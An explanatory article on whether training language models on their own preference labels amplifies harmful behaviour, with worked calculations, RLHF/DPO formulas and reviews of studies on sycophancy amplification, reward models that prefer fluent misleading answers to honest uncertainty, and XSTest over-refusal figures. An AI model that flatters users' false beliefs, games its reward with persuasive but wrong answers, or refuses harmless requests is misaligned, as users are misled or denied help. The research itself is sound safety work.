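# Can reinforcement learning from self-generated preferences reinforce harmful behaviour when the comparisons are poorly calibrated?

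## How a model is trained on its own preferences, and what calibration means

In preference training, a language model produces two responses to the same prompt, a person or a program labels one of them as better, and training makes responses like the better one more likely. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists preference training as one of three methods that developers apply after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Supervised examples teach the model to answer questions, preference training shapes style and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

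Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them. In some of these methods, the model in training, or a copy of it, labels its own responses. These labels are self-generated preferences. The worry is that if the model already has a bad habit, its own labels now determine which responses count as better in training.

### From a pair of responses to a trained policy

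In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected theirs at the AI company Anthropic by having crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Their base set had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness set, the workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse one.

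A label on one pair says nothing about the next response the policy will write. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to give any response a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects these scores to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

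Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the predicted probability that one beats the other depends only on the gap between them. Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance of winning, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores so that the labelled winners receive high probabilities. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same procedure for image generators, explains that this moves the predicted win probabilities towards the win rates in the data. If labellers chose one sort of response over another 70 per cent of the time, the reward model's prediction moves towards 70 per cent whether or not the labellers were right, because training compares its predictions only with the labels. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement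 Learning and Human Feedback*, therefore treat the reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate representation of human values.

Next comes the reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. The usual choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single step. Over many steps, though, the policy could still wander off into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. To prevent this, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. PPO then maximises

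average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference model)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to the policy's responses, and β sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

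The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which will be useful later:

policy(y) is proportional to reference(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The ideal policy takes the probability that the reference model gives to a response y and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, and the score gap corresponds to a 75 per cent preference for A, or odds of 3 to 1. With β at 1, the ideal policy produces A three times as often as B. With β at 0.1, the odds are raised to the tenth power, about 59,000 to 1, so a moderate preference becomes a near-certainty. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, whether or not the change is an improvement. It also does not protect against habits the reference model already has, since it pulls the policy back towards them. Developers do not always rely on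 it much. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula above also runs backwards. If the reward fixes the ideal policy, then the policy reveals the reward: it is β times the logarithm of policy(y)/reference(y), plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs and the two models:

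loss = −log σ( β log[policy(A)/reference(A)] − β log[policy(B)/reference(B)] )

A is the response labelled the winner, and σ(x) is again 1/(1 + e^−x). Each DPO training step makes A more likely relative to B, and the step is larger when the policy's implied ranking contradicts the label.

### Labels without people

Nothing in this machinery requires a human being. It needs a winner for each pair, and a model can name one in several ways.

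One source of preferences is the model's confidence in its answer. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) have a model work through each question ten times, rank the attempts by the probability margin behind the final answer, and train on the ranking. In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) also use confidence, but directly as the reward, without a preference model. Another source is a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question many times and the most frequent answer counts as right.

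The model can also act as a judge, with a prompt telling it to score or compare its own responses. The judge can work from written principles, such as a rule to choose the response that gives less help with violence. People then write the principles instead of providing individual labels. Researchers call training on a model's verdicts reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), whether the judge is the policy itself or another model.

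Confidence and votes measure how strongly a model's outputs agree with one another. A verdict is a direct judgment of which response is better, though it still comes from the same weights that produced the responses.

### What calibration is

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70 per cent of the labels it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort the labels into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of labels in it.

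For example, a model might give 50 answers at 90 per cent confidence and another 50 at 60 per cent. If 35 answers in the first bin are right, its accuracy there is 70 per cent, a gap of 20 points. If 30 in the second bin are right, its accuracy there is 60 per cent, a gap of 0 points. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 10 points.

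Before applying their own method, van Niekerk and colleagues tested two small models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 answered 86 per cent correctly and had an ECE of 12 points. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 answered 54 per cent correctly and had an ECE of 43 points. If all of that error was overconfidence, Qwen's average confidence was about 97 per cent.

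Calculating ECE requires the correct answers, which a method without labels does not have. Developers can therefore check calibration on a labelled test set but not on the data they train on. A low ECE also does not mean that a judge is informative. If the better response is equally often first and second, a judge that reports 50 per cent for every pair has an ECE of zero but gives no information about which response is better.

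Calibration in preference training was first a question about human labels. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested whether the scores of their reward models, which they called preference models, predicted how often crowdworkers would choose one response over another. They plotted accuracy against the gap between the two responses' scores and compared the result with the Bradley–Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning they picked the crowdworkers' choice a little more often than their scores implied.

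Bai and colleagues cared about calibration because they were about to use the score as the reward. If a gap of 1 means that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time, then a rise in reward during training predicts a rise in human approval. They limited this claim to text similar to the training data and to scores in the range they had examined, whereas reinforcement learning pushes towards higher scores, where calibration got worse. When they later compared successive versions of a policy, the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward model's predictions.

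These models were calibrated to the crowdworkers' choices, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with those choices only about 63 per cent of the time. Calibration also depends on the source of the labels in every method without human labels. If the policy replaces the crowdworkers, a perfectly calibrated reward model predicts the policy's own preferences perfectly.

### Three faults in a set of comparisons

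"Poorly calibrated comparisons" can refer to quite different defects. Imagine a judge that labels 100 pairs and gets 80 of them right. The 20 mistakes could come about in any of these ways:

| Fault | Where the 20 wrong labels fall | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Anywhere, without regard to content | 80% on every pair | 0 points |
| Misplaced confidence | Anywhere, without regard to content | 99% on every pair | 19 points |
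| Systematic labelling error | On the 20 pairs in which the worse response sounds more polished | 80% on every pair | 0 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) detects only the overconfident judge. It is equally low for the judge that makes random errors and the judge that prefers polish to substance whenever the two conflict, because it averages over all pairs at a given confidence. An evaluator would have to suspect a bias toward polish in advance, and score the 20 conflicting pairs separately, to discover that the second judge gets all of them wrong.

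Random label noise is chance error, such as when a tired labeller presses the wrong button or a judge gives different verdicts on the same close pair in different runs. With enough data these errors partly cancel, and the better response still wins on average as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

When confidence is misplaced, the probability attached to a label is wrong. This may do little damage if training uses only the order of two responses, because a judge that overstates every probability in the same way produces the same labels as a well-calibrated one. It becomes a problem when developers weight or filter pairs by confidence, or when the overstatement is greater for some answers than for others, because a wrong answer can then rank above a right one. Van Niekerk and colleagues give an example from a model before they trained it. Asked what one gains by thinking hard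 about a new subject, the model gave "fatigue" a probability of 0.993 and the correct answer, "knowledge", 0.004. Any ranking by confidence would put "fatigue" first. The miscalibration then produces a wrong label, and if this recurs for the same sort of question, the labelling error becomes systematic.

Systematic labelling errors favour the worse response for a recurring reason. People make them too. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Their reward models were also confidently wrong on a few test comparisons, all between an honest admission of ignorance and a fluent, helpful-sounding but misleading response. In the worst case, the reward model strongly preferred a confident explanation of American presidential elections, with the wrong number of electors, to a plain "I don't know". Anthropic researchers had written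 the misleading response by hand, so it was unlike the model-written text that the reward model had learned from, and Bai and colleagues took the result as a sign that such models are easy to fool. More labels from the same source would not have helped, since they would have contained the same preference.

### Calibrated about the wrong question

Even a judge with none of these faults can be well calibrated about whether an answer is correct and still be useless for judging whether it is harmful. Confidence and votes concern only correctness, and a small calculation shows how far apart correctness and harmlessness can be.

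Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on chemistry questions, so that 90 per cent of its answers at 90 per cent confidence are right, and 60 per cent of those at 60 per cent confidence. Suppose also that one answer in five contains an insult at both levels of confidence. If one answer is drawn at random from each group and exactly one of the two is insulting, the more confident answer will be the insulting one half the time, so confidence is no better than chance for identifying the harmful answer.

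The problem is worse when the questions ask for instructions that would injure somebody if they worked, because the correct answers are then the harmful ones. In 36 out of 100 of the same pairs, the confident answer works and the hesitant one does not, and in 6 out of 100 the reverse is true. Ranking by confidence therefore picks the harmful answer in six of every seven pairs where only one answer works. The model's confidence is still accurate, with an ECE of zero, so recalibrating it would change nothing.

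The arithmetic is invented, but Bai and colleagues saw something close to it with human labels. Reward models that they trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. This means that the scores tended to favour the worse response on the other question, rather than being irrelevant to it. The helpfulness-only models were the same kind that had followed the calibration curve so closely. Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem, but this required people to label harm.

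### What the model brings with it

A model usually has harmful tendencies before it starts training on its own preferences. Pre-training text comes from people with all sorts of aims and abilities, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that many of these are not worth imitating. For example, a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not repeat it in half its answers. Earlier rounds of tuning also shape these tendencies. The policies that Bai and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful responses than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Even the full training made the model's text about different social groups more positive without removing the bias between them. Earlier studies that van Niekerk and colleagues review also found that models are often less well calibrated after RLHF than before.

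A model may therefore already have a harmful tendency and an unreliable sense of its own accuracy when it begins to label its own responses. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that where a model is confidently wrong, training on its confidence may reinforce the error. Over several rounds, they write, an unconstrained loop could drift away from what people want and produce reasoning that is "highly confident but unaligned or sycophantic". In a small check, they found no increase in safety-related bias after training on arithmetic and common-sense questions, but they did not test the repeated loop.

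The open question is whether training on self-generated preferences causes amplification, meaning that a harmful behaviour becomes more frequent or stronger than it was before training. If it does, better calibration can help when the model is overconfident in its comparisons, but it cannot reverse a comparison that reliably favours the harmful response.

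## What an error in the comparisons does to the trained model

The exact effect of biased labels on harmful behaviour can be calculated in a simplified case. Suppose that every response to a prompt is either harmful or harmless, and that responses of the same type get the same score. Among pairs with one response of each type, a fraction q of the labels favour the harmful one. The effect then follows from the Bradley–Terry model and the formula for the ideal policy.

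### One round of training

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins with probability q must score log(q/(1−q)) more than its rival. If a harmful response wins with probability 0.55, its odds of winning are 55/45, or 1.22, so it must score log(1.22) = 0.20 more.

By the formula for the ideal policy, the ratio of harmful to harmless responses then changes by a factor of e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. This gives

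odds of harm after training = odds of harm before × (q/(1−q))^(1/β)

The odds of harm are the harmful share divided by the harmless share. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for two responses. It implies that the trained policy reproduces the reward model's preferences if β, the size of the penalty, is 1 and the reference model gave both responses equal probability. Otherwise the result generally also depends on β and on the probabilities the reference model gave the responses.

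Suppose 20 per cent of the reference model's responses are harmful, which makes the odds 0.25. The table shows where training ends up.

| Labels favouring the harmful response (q) | β | Rounds | Harmful share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 55% | 1 | 10, each penalised for drifting from the original model | 23% |
| 55% | 1 | 10, each penalised for drifting from the latest model | 65% |
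| 55% | 0.1 | 1 | 65% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 1 | 3% |

Raising q from 45 to 55 per cent changes the result from a model that has almost lost the habit to one that shows it in two responses out of three. With no penalty, the policy only maximises reward, so any majority for one response is enough to make the model produce it every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias* gives the example of a 51 to 49 split between two responses.

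Training of this kind can strengthen a behaviour but cannot create one, because the formula multiplies the probabilities the reference model already gives to its responses. If the reference model never gives a harmful response, the share of harmful responses stays at zero. If it gives one in 10,000 responses, the settings that raised the share from 20 per cent to 65 per cent raise it to about seven in 10,000.

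### A fixed or a moving reference model

The two ten-round rows differ only in which model the penalty measures drift from. If the penalty always measures drift from the original model, and the labels do not change, every round has the same best policy, so the tenth round ends at 23 per cent, as the first did.

If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the odds of a harmful response grow by a factor of 1.22 per round. Harmful responses make up more than half of all responses by the seventh round and 93 per cent after twenty. No single round adds more than about five percentage points, so a developer who compares each model only with the one before it sees only small changes. Ten rounds with β at 1 have the same effect as one round with β at 0.1, since both multiply the odds by 1.22 to the tenth power.

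### The three faults in the same calculation

Random label noise moves q towards one half. If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, a q of 0.45 becomes 0.47, and with β at 0.1 the harmful share falls to 7 per cent instead of 3. The same noise also weakens labels that favour harm, so a q of 0.55 becomes 0.53 and the share rises to 45 per cent instead of 65. Training changes nothing when exactly half the labels are flipped, because q is then 0.5, and it reverses direction only when more than half are flipped.

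Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, reach a similar result for repeated training in which some of the labels come from people with a different goal. If that goal is positively correlated with the true standard, the model still improves by the true standard. Improvement is no longer guaranteed when the correlation is negative, and quality may go up and down without reaching its maximum.

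Overconfidence makes the effect larger. Suppose the harmful response should get a probability of 0.55 but the judge records 0.9, and training uses the recorded number. With β at 1, the odds of harm are multiplied by 9 and the harmful share rises to 69 per cent instead of 23. Overconfidence also makes improvements larger. If the judge records 0.1 where 0.45 would be right, the share falls to 3 per cent instead of 17.

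A judge can be overconfident in effect without stating any probability. If it favours one type of response by only 55 to 45 but always records its favourite as the winner, every label favours that type. A majority vote exaggerates a narrow lead in the same way. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes the problem for ordinary labelling. If two thirds of the health workers in a set of photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them, a model that always picks the most likely label will label everyone a nurse. The next model then learns from those labels. A model that assigns "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the proportion the same.

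Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how far such a bias can grow. They assume that each trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, and that every round adds m labels from people and k from the model. The bias then never moves more than δ × (m + k)/m from where it started. The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 10δ with nine model labels for every human one. If no human labels are added, the theorem gives no limit. The result covers models that learn to imitate labels, not models that learn from preference pairs, so it does not directly apply to RLHF or DPO.

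Systematic labelling error is the fault that can push q above one half and keep it there, and an average over all prompts can hide this. Suppose q is 0.45 on four fifths of the prompts and 0.65 on the rest. Overall, the labels favour the harmless response in 51 per cent of mixed pairs. With β at 0.1, however, training lowers the harmful share to 3 per cent on the first group and raises it to 99 per cent on the second, so the overall harmful share rises from 20 to 22 per cent.

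Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found this sort of split in publicly available reward models. They studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing responses scored higher on average, and decreased on the others. The experiment selected from a fixed model's responses and did not train the model, but it confirms that the direction of the scores predicts the direction of the change.

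In the simplified case, the direction of the labels determines whether harm grows, while their confidence, the penalty and the number of rounds determine how much. Correcting the judge's overconfidence would reduce the harmful share from 69 per cent to 23 per cent, still above the model's initial 20 per cent.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The calculation assumes that training finds the best possible policy, but developers stop long before that. The formula turns even a 51 per cent preference into near-certainty at the penalty of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, so the stopping point probably matters more than the penalty in runs like theirs. A real network also cannot adjust its behaviour on each prompt separately, because all prompts share the same weights. A bad label on one question can therefore change its responses to others, which the formula leaves out.

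Another assumption is that there are only two types of response, each with a single score. Real harmful responses vary, and strong optimisation favours those with the highest scores. Suppose that, of every 100 responses, 80 are harmless and score 0, 19 are harmful and score −0.5, and one is harmful but so persuasive that it scores 2. The harmless response wins 60 per cent of the mixed pairs. With β at 1, the harmful share falls from 20 to 19 per cent. With β at 0.1, it rises to almost 100 per cent, because the formula multiplies the probability of the persuasive response, relative to that of a harmless one, by e^20, or about 485 million. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(reward/β) across the starting model's responses. Under weak optimisation, this means that the type with the higher average score becomes more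 common. That need not be the type that wins more often, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. A count of wins therefore reliably predicts which type will become more common only when scores within each type are similar.

Of the assumptions here, a constant q fits self-generated preferences least well, because when the judge is a copy of the policy, training changes the judge too. If q starts at 0.55 and rises by 0.01 a round, ten rounds with a moving reference bring the harmful share to 92 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if q stays constant. If q falls by 0.01 a round, the share peaks at 31 per cent and then drops to 23 per cent by the tenth round.

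Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse such a feedback loop for human users whose tastes shift towards whatever the model shows them. When the model trains only on outputs that users have selected, an output with a large enough head start in both the model and users' tastes eventually crowds out all the others. A model that judges its own outputs does so without outside preferences, so its initial tendencies could matter even more, although Wei and colleagues did not study that case.

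*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that rewards itself. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, and each round uses the latest model as its reference. Under the formula for the ideal policy, this reward raises the odds between two responses to the power 1 + 1/β in every round, so the response that starts out more likely becomes even more likely. With β at 1, a harmful response that starts at 60 per cent rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent over three rounds, while one that starts at 40 per cent falls to 4 per cent.

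Fu and colleagues use their results to explain why self-rewarding succeeds. They prove that the disadvantage of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. However, they call a model poor when it is undecided, and they define failure as the trained model giving its own favourite response a probability of one half or less. A model that has become certain of a harmful response therefore counts as a success.

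### Models retrained on their own selected outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study where repeated selection leads. Their example is image generators that offer users several pictures for each request. Users pick one, the chosen pictures end up in later training sets, and the next model learns to imitate them. The training uses no reward model and no rejected examples. The proof would apply equally if a program, rather than users, picked the pictures.

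In each round of Ferbach and colleagues' mathematical model, the generator produces K candidates, and someone picks one with probability proportional to e^reward. As K becomes very large, the next model's probability for each output approaches the current model's probability times e^reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the ideal-policy formula with β = 1 and the current model as the reference. They note that t rounds of selection are therefore equivalent to one round of RLHF with β = 1/t.

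The harmful share still rises when each choice is among only a few options, but it rises more slowly. If the generator offers only pairs and q is 0.55, the harmful share in the worked example goes from 20 to 21.6 per cent in one round and reaches 40 per cent after ten, compared with 65 per cent for very large K.

Their main theorem describes the end state. The model converges to its starting version restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, and everything with a lower reward disappears. The theorem assumes that

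- the reward stays fixed and has an upper limit;
- the starting model gives some probability to outputs that reach this limit;
- each new model reproduces the selected data perfectly.

In the worked example, if q is above one half, the harmful responses have the highest reward, so their share approaches 100 per cent however small their advantage is. The theorem also covers a judge that is indifferent to harm. Responses with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so selection preserves any bias among the starting model's top-scoring responses. If 20 per cent of all the starting model's responses are harmful, but 40 per cent of its top-scoring ones are, then 40 per cent of the final model's responses will be harmful.

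Ferbach and colleagues saw this kind of bias appear when they used confidence as the reward. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier recognised with high confidence. The reward did not refer to any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the classes became more unequal over successive rounds.

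Mixing in real data limited this. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal in size, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with enough real data the model stays within a fixed distance of that data, however many rounds follow. In the worked example with pairs, the same mixture would hold the harmful share at about 21 per cent if 20 per cent of the real data were harmful, and at about 5 per cent if only 5 per cent were. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how much of the real data is harmful. Mixing in samples from the starting model also stabilises training, but it reintroduces that model's harmful responses in every round.

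Later work supports part of this and qualifies the rest. Wei, Xie and colleagues show that with a large enough share of reference data, training reaches the same end state from any starting point, even when preferences drift. Wei and Zhang show that real data alone cannot guarantee that the model improves on its starting point when the wrong labels conflict with the true standard.

### When harmful responses are also the better written ones

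Labels can favour harmful responses even if the judge has no preference for harm. A label records which response won, but not why. If harmful responses tend to be clearer or more complete, they will win more often for those reasons.

For example, suppose a judge looks only at quality. It picks a good response over a poor one 90 per cent of the time, and chooses at random when the two are equal in quality. If 80 per cent of the harmful responses and 50 per cent of the harmless ones are good, then in pairs with one of each, the harmful response wins 62 per cent of the time.

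The effect of these labels depends on what the reward model learns from them. If it correctly learns to reward quality alone, harm still increases, because good responses are harmful more often than poor ones. But by the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues, the harmful share of all responses cannot rise above 29 per cent, which is the harmful share of the good ones. If the reward model instead learns to treat the harmful trait as a sign of quality, and scores responses by that trait alone, this limit does not apply. With q at 0.62 and β at 0.1, the harmful share rises from 20 to 97 per cent.

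The labels do not always determine whether the reward model learns to score quality or harmfulness. If every high-quality response in the training pairs is harmful and every low-quality one is harmless, both scores predict the labels equally well. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee argue in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that RLHF can amplify an unwanted trait in this way when the trait is closely tied to qualities that annotators want.

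Better calibration would not help here either. The reward model needs pairs that separate quality from harmfulness, such as a good harmless response that beats a poor harmful one. In the example, these make up 10 per cent of mixed pairs, while pairs of a good harmful response and a poor harmless one make up 40 per cent. When the policy writes both responses, the number of informative pairs depends on how it already responds. If its harmless responses are nearly always refusals of a few words, it will produce very few such pairs.

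## Ranking answers by confidence: Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback

Whether training reinforces harmful behaviour depends on how often the preference labels rank a harmful response above a harmless one. Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (RLSF) ranks responses by the model's confidence in its final answer, so the labels favour harm if the model tends to be more confident when its response is harmful. Van Niekerk and colleagues designed the method for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, where they hoped confident answers would usually be right.

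### From ten answers to a ranking

RLSF takes its measure of confidence from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024), which aimed to get a model to reason step by step without being told to. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, which gives a single response. Wang and Zhou instead took the ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each, which gave ten responses.

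One test question asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second one costs 60 per cent of that. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2 model answered "$60.00" without showing any working. When it started instead from its tenth most likely first token, it worked through the sum and reached the correct answer, $64.

RLSF generates ten responses in the same way and then finds the final answer in each. A program adds "So the answer is" to the end of the response, lets the model complete the sentence, and looks for the same text in the original response. For each token of that answer, it calculates the gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely tokens. The confidence score is the average of these gaps.

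Suppose a response ends in "64", written as two tokens. The model gives "6" a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, a gap of 0.85. It then gives "4" a probability of 0.97 and the runner-up 0.02, a gap of 0.95. The response's score is the average of the two gaps, 0.90. Another response ends in "60", with probabilities of 0.40 against 0.35 for the first digit and 0.50 against 0.43 for the second. Its gaps are 0.05 and 0.07, so it scores 0.06 and ranks below the first response. The gap is more informative than the probability alone, because a token with a probability of 0.50 is only slightly ahead of a runner-up at 0.43 but far ahead of one at 0.02.

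PaLM 2's real scores for the glasses problem were just as far apart. The worked solution scored 0.994, while four responses with the answer 60 scored between 0.029 and 0.058. A majority vote would have chosen 60. On the first 100 problems of GSM8K, picking the most confident of the ten responses raised accuracy from 44 to 72 per cent, and 88 of the 100 selected responses contained step-by-step reasoning. Picking the response with the highest overall probability gave only 37 per cent, which is worse than greedy decoding, so accuracy depends heavily on which part of the response is used to measure confidence.

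The top-scoring answer is more trustworthy than the rest of the ranking. When Wang and Zhou asked a model whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year, the two responses that first recalled the year, 1964, scored 0.949 and 0.978. Among the responses that did not recall the year, the correct answer "He was born in an even year" scored 0.0, while the wrong answer "Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year" scored 0.117. Choosing only the best answer avoids comparing those two, but a method that ranks all ten responses can turn them into a preference pair that favours the wrong answer.

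Ten ranked responses supply up to 45 pairs. Each pair records only the winner, so a win by 0.994 to 0.029 in confidence counts the same as one by 0.058 to 0.032.

Van Niekerk and colleagues either train a reward model on these pairs and then optimise the policy with PPO, or train the policy on the pairs directly with DPO. A frozen copy of the starting model produces the pairs, so the judge does not change as the policy does. The published experiments cover a single round. In the PPO objective as they write it, the penalty measures drift from the policy before the latest update rather than from the original model, so it does not limit how far the policy can move in total.

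After training, the model gives one greedy response per question. The aim is to get most of the benefit of choosing among ten responses with a tenth of the compute.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

The table gives accuracy in per cent and then expected calibration error (ECE) in points. Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, ARC Easy has elementary science questions, and MultiArith is a second set of arithmetic problems.

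| Model and test | Before training | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.46 / 25.12 | 61.13 / 19.64 | 59.79 / 30.91 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 96.96 / 16.12 | 97.04 / 5.12 | 97.05 / 18.83 |
| Qwen 2.5, GSM8K | 53.67 / 42.86 | 58.62 / 41.92 | 50.73 / 38.15 |
| Qwen 2.5, MultiArith | 79.44 / 20.75 | 78.06 / 18.35 | 71.62 / 25.12 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.57 / 12.24 | 88.14 / 12.54 | 84.74 / 17.43 |
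| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.12 / 7.43 | 98.83 / 7.81 | 96.13 / 10.52 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six cases with PPO and calibration improved in four, whereas with DPO accuracy fell in four cases and calibration got worse in five. The contrast is clearest for Phi-2. Both algorithms made it more accurate, but its ECE fell by 5 points with PPO and rose by 6 with DPO.

One possible reason is that DPO trains on every pair as if its label were correct, and its loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens. PPO instead relies on a reward model fitted to patterns across many pairs, which may average out some of the narrow or mistaken wins. Van Niekerk and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they do recommend softening the labels slightly in DPO to get better-calibrated responses.

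Even the PPO results are weaker than the abstract's claim of "restoring well-behaved calibration". Qwen's ECE on GSM8K fell by less than a point, to about 42. Better calibration also did not always lead to a better answer. The model that had been almost certain of the wrong answer, "fatigue", rather than "knowledge" was less overconfident after training, but it still gave "fatigue" a probability of 0.712 and "knowledge" 0.138.

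Van Niekerk and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, which contains pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. On the mathematics questions, the model trained on Qwen's confidence matched the human choice 76 per cent of the time, and the one trained on Gemma's confidence 81 per cent. Two reward models trained on human preferences reached 97 per cent. Gemma was both better calibrated than Qwen on arithmetic and much more accurate, so its better labels could be due to either.

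With an error rate of 19 to 24 per cent, the confidence labels on mathematics are right much more often than they are wrong. They were also good enough to train on. Qwen scored 59 per cent on GSM8K after RLSF with PPO, whereas its accuracy fell to 47 per cent when van Niekerk and colleagues trained it with one of the 97 per cent reward models. However, none of these figures measures harm.

### The safety test

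For safety, van Niekerk and colleagues used *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of prompts designed mainly to detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. It contains 250 safe questions worded like dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. It also has 200 unsafe questions for contrast, usually made by changing a few words of a safe one. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues read each response and marked it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. They counted inaccurate answers as compliance because they were not testing knowledge.

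The set needs both safe and unsafe questions because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect result on the unsafe ones and the worst result on the safe ones. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 22 per cent. An early model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. Röttger and colleagues caution that the unsafe questions are there to check the findings on the safe ones and are not a full test of safety. They call a model well calibrated if it answers the safe questions and refuses the unsafe ones, which is different from having a low ECE.

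Van Niekerk and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare responses from before and after RLSF, and reported how often it chose the later one. They did not report refusals. The win rate was 50.73 per cent after training on the two arithmetic sets, 51.82 per cent after training on CommonsenseQA, and 63.24 per cent after training on the XSTest prompts themselves.

If the training made no difference, the expected win rate would be 50 per cent. Even if GPT-4o compared responses to all 450 prompts, chance could easily move the figure by four or five points. The results after training on arithmetic and common sense are therefore consistent with no change, while the result after training on XSTest is too large to be due to chance.

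A win rate does not measure how often a model does harm. Suppose the original model gives harmful responses to 5 of 100 prompts, and the trained model gives harmful responses to those 5 and 5 more. The judge rejects the trained model's responses to the 5 new ones but prefers its wording on 63 of the other 95 prompts. The trained model then has a win rate of 63 per cent, even though it gives twice as many harmful responses as the original.

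Several changes could produce the actual figure of 63 per cent. The trained model might have refused more of the unsafe requests, which would be an improvement. It might have refused more of the safe ones, which XSTest counts as a fault but a judge that favours caution might reward. Or its responses might have been clearer. Counting refusals on each half of the set, as Röttger and colleagues did, would have distinguished between these explanations.

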